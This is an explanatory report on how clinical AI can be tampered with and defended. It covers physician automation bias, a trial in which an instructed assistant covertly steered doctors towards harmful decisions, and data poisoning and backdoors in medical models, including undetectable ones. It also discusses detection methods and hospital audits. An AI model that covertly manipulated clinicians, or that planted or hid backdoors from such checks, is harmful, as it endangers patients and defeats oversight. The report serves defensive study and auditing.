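Clinicians can notice a wrong answer without understanding the model if they can judge the case themselves. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of this safeguard, run in the summer of 2025. Forty-four physicians in Pakistan, all with 20 hours of AI training that included how to evaluate AI output critically, diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. They could consult ordinary references and advice from ChatGPT (GPT-4o).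 The researchers gave one group advice without errors and inserted errors into the other group's advice on three of the six cases.

Physicians with error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those with flawed advice. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If both groups did equally well on the three cases where neither received errors, the group with flawed advice scored about 28 points lower on the other three. The trial had no group without AI advice, so it doesn't show whether physicians did worse with flawed advice than with none.

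Participants could choose whether to use ChatGPT, and about 70% in both groups did, according to NEJM Clinician. The errors therefore don't seem to have discouraged physicians from asking it for advice.

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a remedy in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, again with serious errors in three. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a traffic light. The rating was averaged from three language models from different families. That group scored 7.6 points higher than the physicians who saw only the advice (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

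The trial tested the two cues together, so it is unclear which helped. The traffic light would probably be most useful against an attack that affects only one model. If an attacker has falsified the patient's record, all the models may rely on the same false facts and rate the wrong advice highly. The benchmark figure could give false reassurance about a model with a backdoor.

### Citations that seem to support a wrong answer

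Some language models cite sources so that doctors can check their answers. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) studied how 46 physicians in dermatology used such citations. Each physician answered 16 questions alone. After each question, they saw an answer from CORA, a system that searches guidelines and a textbook, and the passages it cited. They judged whether each passage supported CORA's answer and could then change their own.

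Physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% after they saw CORA's answers. They corrected 110 wrong answers but also changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. Their responses depended strongly on whether they thought a citation supported CORA's answer.

| Situation | No citation seemed to support CORA | At least one citation seemed to support CORA |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, CORA right: physician adopted CORA's answer | 17 of 50 (34.0%) | 93 of 121 (76.9%) |
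| Physician right, CORA wrong: physician kept their own answer | 23 of 25 (92.0%) | 8 of 23 (34.8%) |

The figures in the last row come from only 48 decisions. The researchers didn't assign good or bad citations at random, so some wrong answers may have looked well supported because the questions were difficult. Still, the difference is large, and checking the citations did not reliably protect these physicians.

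CORA's errors were accidental, but an attacker can make a citation fully support a wrong answer by planting a false passage in the library that the model searches. A doctor who checked the citation would need to consult another source to discover the error, which Chanda and colleagues had asked participants not to do.

### Whether experience protects

Beginners seem especially vulnerable to misleading explanations. *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 111 novice medical students. Misleading AI explanations made the students' diagnoses less accurate, while correct explanations did not significantly improve accuracy compared with no explanation. The students' confidence did not reliably distinguish their right answers from their wrong ones, so a supervisor could not have relied on it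 to find the errors.

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Duhaime and colleagues, 2025; journal version August 2026) tested 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians on skin diagnosis with AI assistance. Explanations from a language model raised lay people's accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and lowered it by about 21% when it was wrong, according to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*. The physicians' accuracy held steady even when the AI gave a convincing explanation for a wrong answer. Medical students deferred to wrong advice more than experienced doctors did.

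In Xu's interpretation, experts can check an explanation against what they already know, whereas beginners treat it as part of the evidence. This fits the results of both studies. It also suggests that experience protects doctors mainly on problems they know well, so a senior surgeon may be as easy to mislead as a student about an unusual skin disease.

The protection weakened when physicians saw the AI's answer before forming their own. A hospital could therefore have clinicians record their judgement first. Hatherley and colleagues describe this, and making users wait 30 seconds for the AI's answer, as forms of cognitive forcing. Such measures slow the work, and they don't help when a model acts before a clinician sees the case, for example by moving a scan down the worklist.

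### An assistant with instructions to mislead

Wrong answers in these studies were either accidental or fixed errors that researchers had inserted. An attacker who controls a language model's instructions can also make it argue for a harmful choice. *Adversarial AI easily manipulates expert physician decisions* (Yesil, 2026) describes a randomised experiment with 225 physicians from 42 countries and eight clinical disciplines. The physicians worked through simulated cases in neurocritical care, the intensive care of patients with brain injuries and similar conditions. The AI assistant used the same model throughout, with instructions either to follow expert consensus or to steer the physician covertly towards harm.

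Physicians made harmful choices in 2% of the targeted decisions with the sound assistant and in 49% with the hostile one. The share of correct decisions fell from 83% to 25%. With the hostile assistant, 190 of the 225 physicians made at least one harmful decision, compared with 21 using the sound assistant. Among those 190 physicians, 141 reported nothing unusual about the assistant, and only two suspected that it was steering them. Hudes notes in *Who pays physicians to catch AI medical errors?* that the study is a preprint that has not gone through peer review.

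Yesil reports that clinical experience gave no clear protection, which seems to conflict with the dermatology study. The difference may come from the task, because the primary care physicians could look at the skin lesion and compare it with the AI's answer, while the neurocritical care cases were in writing. Yesil's physicians also came from several disciplines, so some may have had little experience of the decisions they faced. An assistant that is trying to persuade can also choose the most plausible harmful option, whereas accidental errors are sometimes obvious.

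Some physicians may have been much harder to mislead than others. The experiment included 2,485 targeted decisions, or about 11 per physician. If physicians made half of these decisions with the hostile assistant, and each of those had the same independent 49% chance of ending in harm, only about six physicians would have avoided every harmful choice, but 35 did. Part of this gap could reflect differences between the cases, but it would be useful to know whether those 35 checked the advice differently.

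The experiment shows what could happen if an intruder or a dishonest supplier controlled the assistant. It doesn't show how likely that is, and an outsider who plants a sentence in a referral letter would usually have less control. But it undermines the assumption that a doctor's approval makes a compromised assistant safe. A safeguard such as a fixed limit on doses works the same way however persuasive the assistant is.

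### From catching an error to discovering an attack

Clinicians at work may follow AI advice less readily than participants in an experiment do. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports a field trial in which a language model raised a red alert when it classified a clinician's documentation as incorrect or harmful. Experts reviewed 1,000 outputs that accompanied these alerts. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%.

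The experts rated 91.8% of the outputs as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and they considered the clinicians' decisions unjustified in 71.6% of cases, so the clinicians' caution did not consist mainly of rejecting bad advice. These totals don't show how often clinicians followed the 42 outputs that the experts rated as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians who disregard much of a model's advice limit the harm that tampering can do, but they also lose much of the benefit of a sound model.

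A clinician can also protect a patient without discovering the attack. If radiologists caught every miss in the cancer example, no patient would be harmed, but the department would see only about three more model errors a year than usual. Those errors would probably be divided among several radiologists, and each would correct the report and move on.

The hospital would have a better chance of finding the cause if its software kept a record, including the scan, every time a radiologist overruled the model, so that somebody could look for a feature the scans shared. This only works if the radiologist sees the true image. If an attacker has removed the tumour from the scan, as in the CT-GAN experiment, the radiologist will probably agree with the model, and the software will have no disagreement to record.

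## Technical defences against tampered data, models and inputs

Clinicians and explanations of a model's output miss many kinds of tampering, so developers and hospitals also use software to check the training data, the finished model and each new scan or record. Many of these checks need access that hospitals don't have when they buy their models.

| When it acts | Defence | What it needs | Who can use it |
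|---|---|---|---|
| Before or during training | Records of where the data came from | Control over data collection | The developer, and a hospital for data it supplies |
| | Statistical search for poisoned examples | The training data and a model trained on them | The developer, or a hospital that trains or fine-tunes its own model |
| | Training on altered inputs | Control over training | The same |
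| On the finished model | Signed model files | The file and the vendor's public key | The vendor signs, and whoever runs the model checks |
| | Search for a hidden trigger | White-box access | The vendor, or a hospital that holds the weights |
| On each input | Screening or added noise | Black-box access | The hospital or the vendor |
| | Comparison of several models | The outputs of each model | A hospital that can run a second model |

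Hidden instructions to language models need other defences, mainly limits on what an agent can do.

### Records of where training data came from

Data provenance records which machine produced each training example, who submitted it, where its label came from and who changed it later. In the earlier example, a developer had 20,000 X-rays, of which 200 showed a tumour but were labelled "no tumour". If a radiologist rereads 200 randomly chosen X-rays, about two will be poisoned. Large archives also contain honest mistakes, so two more wrong labels would probably not raise suspicion.

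Now suppose the records show that ten technicians each submitted 2,000 X-rays, and that one of them submitted all 200 poisoned ones. Rereading 30 from each technician takes 300 readings and should turn up about three wrong labels from the dishonest one. If honest technicians mislabel 1% of their X-rays, the chance of finding three or more wrong labels in one honest technician's 30 is about 0.3%. The developer would have good reason to check the rest of the suspect technician's work, and could remove it and retrain the model.

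Provenance records show who submitted a label but not whether it is true, and if an attacker used a stolen login, they would name the wrong person. Abtahi and colleagues note that hospital archives often lack such records. For text from the web, a developer can record a page's address but usually can't vouch for its author.

### Spectral signatures

If the records are missing or don't identify anyone, a developer can use statistics to look for poisoned examples. *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Mądry, 2018) describes a method that starts by training a model on the suspect data and recording its internal values at one of the later layers for each example. These values should differ between poisoned X-rays, which the model labels "no tumour" because of the trigger, and healthy ones, which it labels "no tumour" because it detects none. The raw pixels vary too much to show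 this difference.

The software treats each class, meaning all examples with the same label, separately. It computes the average r̄ of the internal values and the direction v in which they vary most. Each example's score is its squared projection on that direction:

sᵢ = ((rᵢ − r̄) · v)²

If the poisoned examples form a small group far from the rest, v will point roughly from one group to the other, and the poisoned examples will have the highest scores. The developer removes the highest-scoring examples and trains a new model.

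Tran and colleagues prove that this works if the poisoned share of the class, ε, is below one half and the squared distance between the two groups' averages is at least 6σ²/ε, where σ² is the largest variance of either group in any direction. If 18,000 X-rays in the example are labelled "no tumour", including the 200 poisoned ones, ε is 1.1% and the averages must be at least about 23σ apart for the proof to apply. The method can work with a smaller gap, but the gap needed for the guarantee grows as the poisoned share shrinks.

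The defence was tested on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small everyday photographs with 5,000 training pictures in each of ten classes. It usually removed all or nearly all of the poisoned pictures. In one test, 57 of 250 remained, but the trigger worked on the retrained model only 2.0% of the time, compared with 1.2% for a model that was never poisoned.

The developer has to guess the largest plausible number of poisoned examples, and the software removes one and a half times that number from every class. With a guess of 250, it would remove 3,750 pictures from the ten classes of CIFAR-10, and at least 3,500 of them would be clean. In a medical archive, many of the clean examples with high scores would probably come from unusual patients, of whom the model already has few examples.

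### Activation clustering

*Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (2018) uses similar internal values but splits each class in two. Software first compresses each example's values to a short list aᵢ. A standard method called k-means then chooses two centres, m₁ and m₂, that minimise

Σᵢ min(‖aᵢ − m₁‖², ‖aᵢ − m₂‖²)

and assigns each example to the nearer centre. A small, separate group may be the poisoned examples.

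*An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) points out that k-means splits even a clean class in two. The developer therefore needs a rule for deciding when the smaller group is suspicious. The survey also warns that poisoned examples with a subtle trigger may not separate clearly enough from clean ones.

### A test on small chest X-rays

The single-author preprint *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection in Healthcare Imaging* (Tamang, September 2026) tested both methods on CIFAR-10 and on 4,708 public chest X-rays shrunk to 28 by 28 pixels. The attack added a visible mark to some images and changed their labels to one target class. Clustering treated the smaller group as suspicious only if it made up at most 35% of its class. Tamang trained five models for each setting.

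The attack succeeded 98.9% of the time with 1% of the X-rays (about 47 images) poisoned. Accuracy on ordinary X-rays was 86.9%, compared with 86.6% without poisoning, so an accuracy test would not have revealed the attack. The detectors did much better than such a test. In the table, AUROC measures how well the spectral score ranks poisoned images above clean ones. The third and fourth columns are derived from the class sizes.

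| Images | Share of all images poisoned | Share of target class poisoned | Highest possible spectral AUROC | Measured spectral AUROC | Poisoned images found by clustering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays | 1% | 4% | 0.99 | 0.986 | 99.6% |
| X-rays | 5% | 16% | 0.94 | 0.940 | 99.8% |
| X-rays | 10% | 28% | 0.90 | 0.894 | 99.5% |
| Photographs | 1% | 9% | 0.96 | 0.934 | 91.6% |
| Photographs | 5% | 33% | 0.85 | 0.811 | 96.0% |
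| Photographs | 10% | 50% | 0.78 | 0.545 | 0% |

Tamang ranked the scores within each class before pooling the classes, so every class, clean or not, has images with top ranks. This keeps the highest possible AUROC below 1. On the X-rays, the measured AUROCs are close to that maximum, so the decline from 0.986 to 0.894 comes from the ranking and not from worse detection.

On the photographs with 10% poisoning, both methods did fail, although the attack had a 97.2% success rate. The likely reason is the size of the target class. If the class makes up a share q of the clean data and the attacker moves a share p of all images into it, the poisoned share of the class is p/(q + p). For CIFAR-10 this is 0.1/(0.1 + 0.1), or 50%. If k-means separated the poisoned images from the clean ones, each group would contain about half of the class, well above the 35% limit, and clustering would flag neither.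 Tamang confirmed that clustering flagged none of the 50,000 images in any of the five runs, but did not check how k-means had split them.

Tamang does not explain why the spectral method failed, but the algebra in Tran and colleagues' proof suggests a cause. If a fraction ε of the class is poisoned and the averages of the clean and poisoned groups are a distance d apart, the clean average lies εd from the class average and the poisoned average lies (1 − ε)d from it. Ignoring variation within the groups, clean images score ε²d² and poisoned images score (1 − ε)²d². Poisoned images therefore score about 100 times as high as clean ones when 9% of the class is poisoned, about four times as high at 33%, and the same at 50%.

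A developer could catch this kind of attack by counting labels, since the target class doubles. The risk is greatest for a rare disease with only a few hundred examples, where a few hundred poisoned ones could make up half the class. An attacker who wants a model to miss disease would normally target the "no disease" label, which is often the most common one, so the poisoned examples would be a small share of that class.

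The good results on X-rays are weak evidence about hospital systems, because the images were tiny, the mark was conspicuous and the attack was not designed to avoid detection. Clustering raised no false alarms on clean X-rays, but in two of five runs it wrongly flagged 1,731 and 1,499 of the 50,000 clean photographs. Combining the methods did not help when both failed, and requiring them to agree cut the share of poisoned X-rays found in one run from 100% to 62%.

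### SCOUT and clinical text

Afane, Satyam and colleagues (2025), in *SCOUT*, search training text for suspicious words. They first train a temporary model on the suspect data. For each word w, the software takes the examples that contain it and carry the label under suspicion, deletes the word and records how much the model's score for that label falls:

S(w) = average of [f(x) − f(x without w)]

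The software flags the words with the highest averages as suspicious. It then removes the examples that have that label and contain any of these words, and the developer trains the final model on the rest. The process adds 19% to 32% to the training time.

In one test, three small language models chose among 22 diagnoses from a description of symptoms. The backdoor's trigger was an ordinary medical word that pushed the models towards diagnoses related to high blood pressure. SCOUT reduced the attack success rate from between 69% and 96% to between 25% and 31%, but a backdoor that works at least a quarter of the time can still harm patients.

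With SCOUT, one model's accuracy on ordinary cases rose from 78.8% to 93.9%, while the other two models became slightly less accurate. Afane and colleagues don't explain the rise, which may be a reporting error, so the accuracy figures need checking.

SCOUT always flags the words above a chosen percentile, so it flags some even in clean data. The most influential words for a diagnosis are often the most informative ones, such as "thirst" for diabetes, and removing the examples that contain them could make the model worse. SCOUT also works less well against triggers spread over a whole passage. When the trigger in film reviews was a writing style, the attack still succeeded 42% to 67% of the time.

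Differential privacy limits how much a single record can change a model, but its guarantee is far too weak to rely on against 200 poisoned records.

### Training on altered inputs

Adversarial training aims to make a model resist faint changes to a scan. At each step, the software calculates the most damaging small change δ to each training image and then adjusts the weights so that the model gives the right answer anyway:

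minimise over θ: average of max ℓ(f(x + δ; θ), y), with no pixel changing by more than ε

In 2018 Mądry and colleagues reported results on CIFAR-10 that became a standard reference. Adversarial training lowered their larger network's accuracy on ordinary pictures from 95.2% to 87.3%, but raised its accuracy under attack from almost zero to 45.8%. Later work has improved on both of the adversarially trained network's figures, with larger models and more training data. Adversarial training also takes several times as much computing per step, because the software has to calculate an attack first.

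Models that resist attack lose accuracy because some useful signals are as faint as the attack. Suppose that a disease makes every pixel of a 224 by 224 image half a grey level brighter on average, and that pixels vary independently by about 25 grey levels. The average of all 50,176 pixels then varies by only 0.11 grey levels, so it separates sick from healthy patients almost perfectly. But an attacker who can darken every pixel by one grey level can more than cancel the signal. A model that resists this attack has to ignore average brightness, so it loses that information for every patient, even when nobody has tampered with the image.

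If adversarial training lowered sensitivity from 90% to 88%, a hospital that sees 200 cancers a year would miss four more. The training would be worthwhile only if it prevented more than four misses a year from altered scans. Signing images at the scanner detects the same changes without reducing accuracy, so it is the better first step where the equipment allows it.

Adversarial training protects only against changes of about the size used in training. Tran and colleagues point out that a trigger can change a few pixels by a large amount, which falls outside that range. Adversarial training also doesn't help if someone has removed a tumour from a scan, because the model should report what the altered scan shows.

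### Signed model files

A vendor can sign a model file the way a scanner signs an image. The hospital, or whoever runs the model for it, checks the signature when the file arrives and each time the software loads it. The check fails if even one weight has changed. The signature should also cover the alert threshold and the code that prepares the images, since an intruder can cause missed tumours by changing either.

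A valid signature shows only that the file is the one the vendor released, so a backdoor added before signing, whether through tampered training data or by a dishonest vendor, passes the check. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so a hospital that adapts a model has to sign the new version itself and record which file it started from.

### Searching a finished model for a trigger

A defender with white-box access can search for a small feature that pushes many different inputs towards the same output. This method, called trigger inversion, doesn't need the original training data.

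Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that an attacker can't plant a trigger rule that nobody else could work out if the rule enters the model only through the labels of poisoned examples. Such an attack works only if ordinary training can learn the rule from those labels. If training can do this with m labelled examples, a defender with m similar examples can run the same training and learn the rule too.

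Kaneko tested three published types of backdoor on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. With 10,000 examples containing the trigger, the attacker's models distinguished triggered from ordinary inputs with 79% to 90% accuracy, and the defender's models with 80% to 88%.

But a hospital that doesn't know about a backdoor has no labelled examples of its trigger. In the cancer example, only four patients a year have the trigger. Kaneko therefore also tried a trigger inversion method, which proposes likely examples without knowing the rule. It worked well for triggers made up of one or two pieces of text. Longer combinations needed more examples, and most runs with ten pieces failed even with 10,000 examples.

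### Backdoors that no practical test can find

A dishonest vendor controls the training and the finished weights, so it can do more than poison examples. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that such a vendor can plant a backdoor that no practical test will find. Anyone with the secret key can change the model's output for any input by altering that input slightly.

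"Undetectable" has an exact meaning here. For every test D that runs in a reasonable time,

|P(D outputs 1 on a backdoored model) − P(D outputs 1 on an honest model)| ≤ negl(λ)

where λ is a security setting, such as the length of the key, and negl(λ) is a quantity that shrinks faster than 1/λᵏ for every k. In practice, an auditor with one model of each kind could do no better than guess which was which. The paper has separate results for auditors with black-box and white-box access.

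| | Black-box access | White-box access |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Any classifier | Two simple types built on random features, including a network with one hidden layer |
| What the attacker controls | The finished model | Only the random numbers used in training |
| What the auditor can use | Inputs and outputs | The weights and the training data |
| Unproven assumption | Secure digital signatures exist | Certain mathematical problems are too hard for any efficient program |
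| Result | The auditor can't find a single input on which the original and backdoored models differ | The auditor can't distinguish a backdoored model from an honest one |

The assumptions are standard in cryptography, and much of today's computer security relies on similar ones. A hospital with only black-box access therefore can't rule out a backdoor by testing, no matter how many scans it uses.

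Goldwasser and colleagues prove that some backdoors are undetectable, not that all are, so their statement that "detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible" is too broad. Their white-box result doesn't cover the deep networks used to read most scans, and it assumes that the attacker runs the training. A technician who can only add poisoned images has much less power. Goldwasser and colleagues think that such poisoning would probably be detectable with methods such as spectral signatures.

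The result also limits what tests of adversarial training can show. A vendor could deliver a model that no practical test can distinguish from a robust one, even though the key holder can alter any input to fool the model. More training on clean data might not help, since the backdoors in the black-box result can survive it.

One possible remedy is a mathematical proof from the vendor that it trained the model as agreed, with random numbers it did not choose. Producing such a proof takes considerably more work than training alone. This approach also suits a hospital that designs its own model and only rents computers, whereas most hospitals buy the vendor's expertise as well.

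### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) proves that a defender can sometimes weaken or remove a backdoor, even an undetectable one, without knowing whether it exists. The methods need only black-box access to the model. Whether they work depends on the true relationship between inputs and labels, which an attacker can't change.

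The idea comes from a property called random self-reducibility. Suppose the true answers follow a rule f with f(x + r) = f(x) + f(r) for all inputs. To find f(x), the defender picks a random r, runs the model on x + r and on r, and subtracts the second output from the first. If r is drawn evenly from the whole range, neither input on its own contains any information about x, so a trigger in x has no effect. If the model is wrong on 1% of random inputs, the result is wrong at most 2% of the time, and the defender can reduce the error by repeating this with new values of r.

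Medical diagnosis has no known rule of this kind. For example, adding two X-rays together doesn't produce an X-ray whose diagnosis is the sum of the two. Hospitals therefore can't yet use the result on their scans, though it does counter the claim that an undetectable backdoor must be accepted.

A cruder method is to add random noise to each scan, run the model several times and average the results. This can disrupt a faint trigger, but Goldwasser and colleagues warned in 2022 that the defender must know roughly how large the attacker's change is. An attacker who knows how much noise to expect can prepare for it, and enough noise to stop a strong trigger may make the model useless on ordinary scans.

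### Screening each scan or record

Other software checks for suspicious inputs before anybody acts on the result. STRIP changes an input in several ways and measures how much the prediction varies. A trigger tends to produce the same answer whatever else is in the input, so STRIP flags inputs whose predictions are unusually stable. It could also flag an input that shows a very obvious disease, which a good model should recognise despite the changes. ONION, a method for text, looks for words that seem out of place.

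Afane and colleagues compared ONION and STRIP with SCOUT. When the trigger was a rare, meaningless string of letters in film reviews, ONION reduced the attack success rate on one model from 100% to 5%. When the trigger was an ordinary medical word, the attack still succeeded 51% to 73% of the time with ONION and 27% to 77% with STRIP. Medical words are hard to detect as triggers because they don't look out of place.

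Even a much better screen would produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a screen caught all four triggered scans among 20,000 in a year and wrongly flagged 1% of the others. It would raise about 204 alarms, only four of them real. That is about four alarms a week, which is manageable if each only prompts a second reading, but if each blocks the result, about 200 patients a year would wait longer for no benefit.

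### Comparing several models

A hospital could also run a second model and investigate when the two disagree. Abtahi and colleagues propose this as a defence against poisoning in their MEDLEY framework (Medical Ensemble Diagnostic system with Leveraged Diversity). MEDLEY runs models from different vendors, or older versions of the same model, and shows clinicians where they disagree instead of averaging their outputs. Staff would first measure how often the models normally disagree, then look for changes, such as a sudden rise in disagreements for one group of patients.

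Abtahi and colleagues label every proposed use of MEDLEY against their attack scenarios as "unvalidated". They have not measured its costs, its false alarms or how well it distinguishes poisoning from drift.

Abtahi and colleagues put disagreement among expert radiologists at 3% to 5% of cases. In the cancer example, if two models disagreed at a similar rate, on 4% of the 20,000 scans, there would be 800 disagreements a year. The backdoor would add about three, too few for anyone to notice in the total. But if a radiologist reread all 800 scans, or about two a day, they would see about three of the four triggered cancers, and those patients could be treated in time even if nobody discovered the attack.

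Comparing two models' outputs helps only if the second model does not have the same weakness. Two products built on the same poisoned public model may share its backdoor, and an older version of a model may have been trained on the same poisoned archive. The comparison also fails against attacks that mislead both models, such as a falsified record or a faint pattern that works on more than one model.

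## Security audits of a deployed clinical model

A hospital that buys a finished product can run few of these defences itself, because it has neither the training data nor the weights, but it can still audit the product. A security audit is a planned check of whether somebody could tamper with a clinical model, its inputs or its settings, and whether the hospital would notice and know what to do. Clinical validation measures how accurate the model is on the hospital's patients, and bias testing compares its accuracy between groups of patients. A product that detects 90% of cancers in both men and women would probably pass both, but it should still fail a security audit if any technician can change its alert threshold without leaving a record.

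### What security adds to an error audit

*The medical algorithmic audit* (Liu, Glocker and colleagues, 2022) sets out a method that is designed to find a model's errors but also suits security work. The auditor defines what the model is for, maps how it could fail, collects documents and earlier results, runs tests, and recommends changes. In the paper's main example, a hip fracture detector had an error rate of 2.5% overall but 50% in patients with abnormal bones or joints. The auditor noticed these patients by reviewing individual errors, then labelled every abnormal hip in the dataset to measure the rate.

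Liu and colleagues wrote mainly about accidental errors, so some of their advice has to change if there may be an attacker. They rank risks by severity, frequency and how easily staff would detect them. The hip fracture audit scored severity and frequency from 1 to 4. A backdoor that causes four missed cancers a year might score 4 for severity and 2 for frequency. Multiplying these gives 8, the same as for a fault that scores 2 for severity and 4 for frequency because it happens several times a day. But the attacker decides how often an attack happens, so a security auditor should rank attacks by how much access they require. The hip fracture audit left out the detection score because staff could not easily detect most of the risks, which a security audit would report as a finding.

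Liu and colleagues also give access to the full training data a low priority, because errors on training examples are a poor guide to errors in use. This is reasonable for accidental errors, but a security auditor would look for poisoning in the training data. Liu and colleagues consider major unpredictable changes to inputs less of a concern in medicine, because hospitals standardise how they produce data. A security auditor can't rely on that standardisation, because the CT-GAN team was able to alter scans on a real hospital network.

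### Inventory and file integrity

Suppose the hospital in the cancer example uses a product that moves suspicious chest X-rays up the radiologists' worklist. The hospital takes 20,000 X-rays a year, of which 200 show cancer. The product runs on a hospital server, and the vendor sends encrypted updates. Staff can submit images and read scores, but they can't see the model's weights or training data.

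The auditor starts by listing every clinical model in use, its version and supplier, who can change its settings and what happens to its output. The list may be long. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) found that hospitals with at least one use for AI reported an average of 9.4 of 16 listed uses. Some hospitals also don't know who made their models. *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* (Huang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) found that the share that were unsure rose from 1.0% in 2023 to 16.8% in 2024. Purchase records and network traffic can reveal products missing from the list. A complete list shows that the hospital knows what it has to protect, but doesn't show whether any of it is sound.

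Next, the auditor computes a fingerprint of the X-ray product's model file and compares it with the vendor's. This works even if the hospital cannot decrypt the file. The vendor's fingerprint should arrive by a separate route from the file, because an intruder who replaced the file in transit could also replace a fingerprint sent with it. The alert threshold and the code that prepares the images need the same check. A match shows that the hospital is running what the vendor released. If the product ran on the vendor's servers, the hospital would have no file to check and would depend on the vendor to say which version produced each score.

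### Replaying a fixed set of scans

The hospital then assembles a reference set of, say, 1,000 old X-rays with well-established diagnoses, 300 of them showing cancer, and records the product's score for each. Until the next update, the product should give the same scores, apart from tiny rounding differences. The auditor can rerun the set every week and investigate any larger change. Most changes to the weights would shift many scores slightly, so this check can reveal a replaced file long before anyone could measure a fall in sensitivity.

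An update will change the model's scores for legitimate reasons, so the auditor should compare the two versions scan by scan. Suppose the old version found 270 of 300 cancers and the new one finds 261, missing ten that the old one found and finding one that it missed. Sensitivity has fallen from 90% to 87%. If gains and losses were equally likely, ten or more losses among eleven changes would happen only 0.6% of the time. If the two versions had instead been tested on different patients, the standard error of the difference would be 2.6 points, and a fall of this size could easily be chance. The hospital should ask the vendor to explain the change, and a radiologist should look at what the ten newly missed scans have in common.

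Passing the weekly replay shows that the product still behaves as it did before on these scans. The replay can't detect tampering that happened before the first run, because the product will give the same tampered scores every week. The hospital should also withhold the scans from the vendor, because a version trained on them would do better on them than on new patients.

### Subgroups, scanners and altered inputs

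The auditor breaks the results down by age, sex and other patient groups, as in a bias test, and also by scanner, referring clinic and how the file arrived. Objects visible in the image can also define groups. Liu and colleagues describe a model that detected collapsed lungs with an AUROC of 0.87 overall, 0.94 on X-rays that showed a chest drain and 0.77 on the rest. Doctors insert chest drains to treat collapsed lungs, so the model had partly learned to recognise patients who had already been diagnosed.

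A pass is weaker evidence when the group tested is small. If the hospital has five scanners, each takes about 40 X-rays with cancer a year. If the product finds 36 of the 40 from one scanner, its true sensitivity on that scanner's images could plausibly be anywhere from 77% to 96%. The result would rule out a complete failure on those images, but not a fall of ten points. Testing many groups also produces false alarms, so Liu and colleagues advise confirming any suspicious result in a larger sample. When a gap is real, a bias auditor would check whether the training data included too few patients from that group. A security auditor would also check whether the files changed on their way from the scanner and who has access to the scanner.

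For the altered-input tests, the auditor copies 300 X-rays and changes the copies in ways that shouldn't affect the diagnosis, such as replacing the patient's name in the header, covering the letters that mark left and right, or adding slight grain. The tests should run on a test server so that the copies never reach a patient's record. If the score depends on the referring doctor's name, the vendor has to explain why the software uses it. A pass shows only that the product tolerates these particular changes. The auditor can't calculate the most damaging change without the model's weights. They could calculate one using a similar public model, but if it fails to fool the product, the two models may be too different.

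### What 300 clean tests show

Suppose none of the 300 alterations moves a score across the alert threshold. If the true failure rate is p and the tests are independent and representative, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. This equals 5% when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1.0%.

The auditor can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate for such changes is below about 1%. In 20,000 X-rays a year, that still allows up to about 200 failures. As a rule of thumb, this upper limit on the failure rate is 3 divided by the number of tests.

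| Tests without a failure | Highest failure rate still plausible (95% confidence) | Failures this allows in 20,000 X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 1,900 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 200 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 20 |
| 15,000 | 0.02% | 4 |

The backdoor in the cancer example affects four scans a year. The auditor would need a random sample of about 15,000 scans, or nine months of the hospital's X-rays, to have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. Somebody would also have to know the correct diagnosis for each scan in the sample.

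These limits apply only to inputs like the ones tested. If none of the 300 X-rays contains the trigger, the product could fail every time the trigger appears and still pass. Finding the trigger by guessing would take too long. Even if the auditor knew that it was some arrangement of 25 black or white pixels in a known place, there would be 2²⁵, or about 33.6 million, possibilities, and testing them all at one a second would take 388 days. Near matches sometimes set off a backdoor too, which would shorten the search, but a real auditor wouldn't know the trigger's size or position.

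### Vendor evidence and logs

Since the hospital can't test for unknown triggers, it has to ask how the vendor tried to prevent and find them. The vendor should say which public model it started from, who could add or relabel training examples, and how it searched the finished model for a backdoor. Liu and colleagues argue that vendors can describe how they collected and labelled their data in a datasheet, without sharing the data. For a security audit, the datasheet should also list who had access at each stage. The hospital should ask for methods and results, including failures, because a certificate doesn't show which attacks the testers tried. Good answers show that the vendor has considered tampering, but they are only the vendor's own account unless an independent assessor has checked them.

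The hospital's logs should record the fingerprint of each X-ray, the product's version, the score, the threshold, where the result went and who changed any setting. To test the logs, the auditor can pick 20 old X-rays at random, try to trace each from the scanner to the radiologist's report, and then rerun the same version of the product on each X-ray to see if the score matches. If all 20 pass, staff could probably reconstruct an attack, although up to 14% of the records could still be faulty. The hospital also has to keep the logs for years, because a missed cancer may take that long to be discovered.

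### Switching the product off

The last step is to test the incident response plan. The plan should name someone who can switch the product off at any hour without asking the vendor. Staff would then go back to reading X-rays in order of arrival, and some urgent ones would wait longer. Liu and colleagues advise weighing the harm of sudden withdrawal against the harm of continued use. They also suggest agreeing in advance on a hard stop, a minimum level of performance below which the hospital immediately stops using the product. For security, a failed fingerprint check or an unexplained change in the weekly replay should also count as a hard stop, because confirming the fall in sensitivity in the cancer example would take 11 years.

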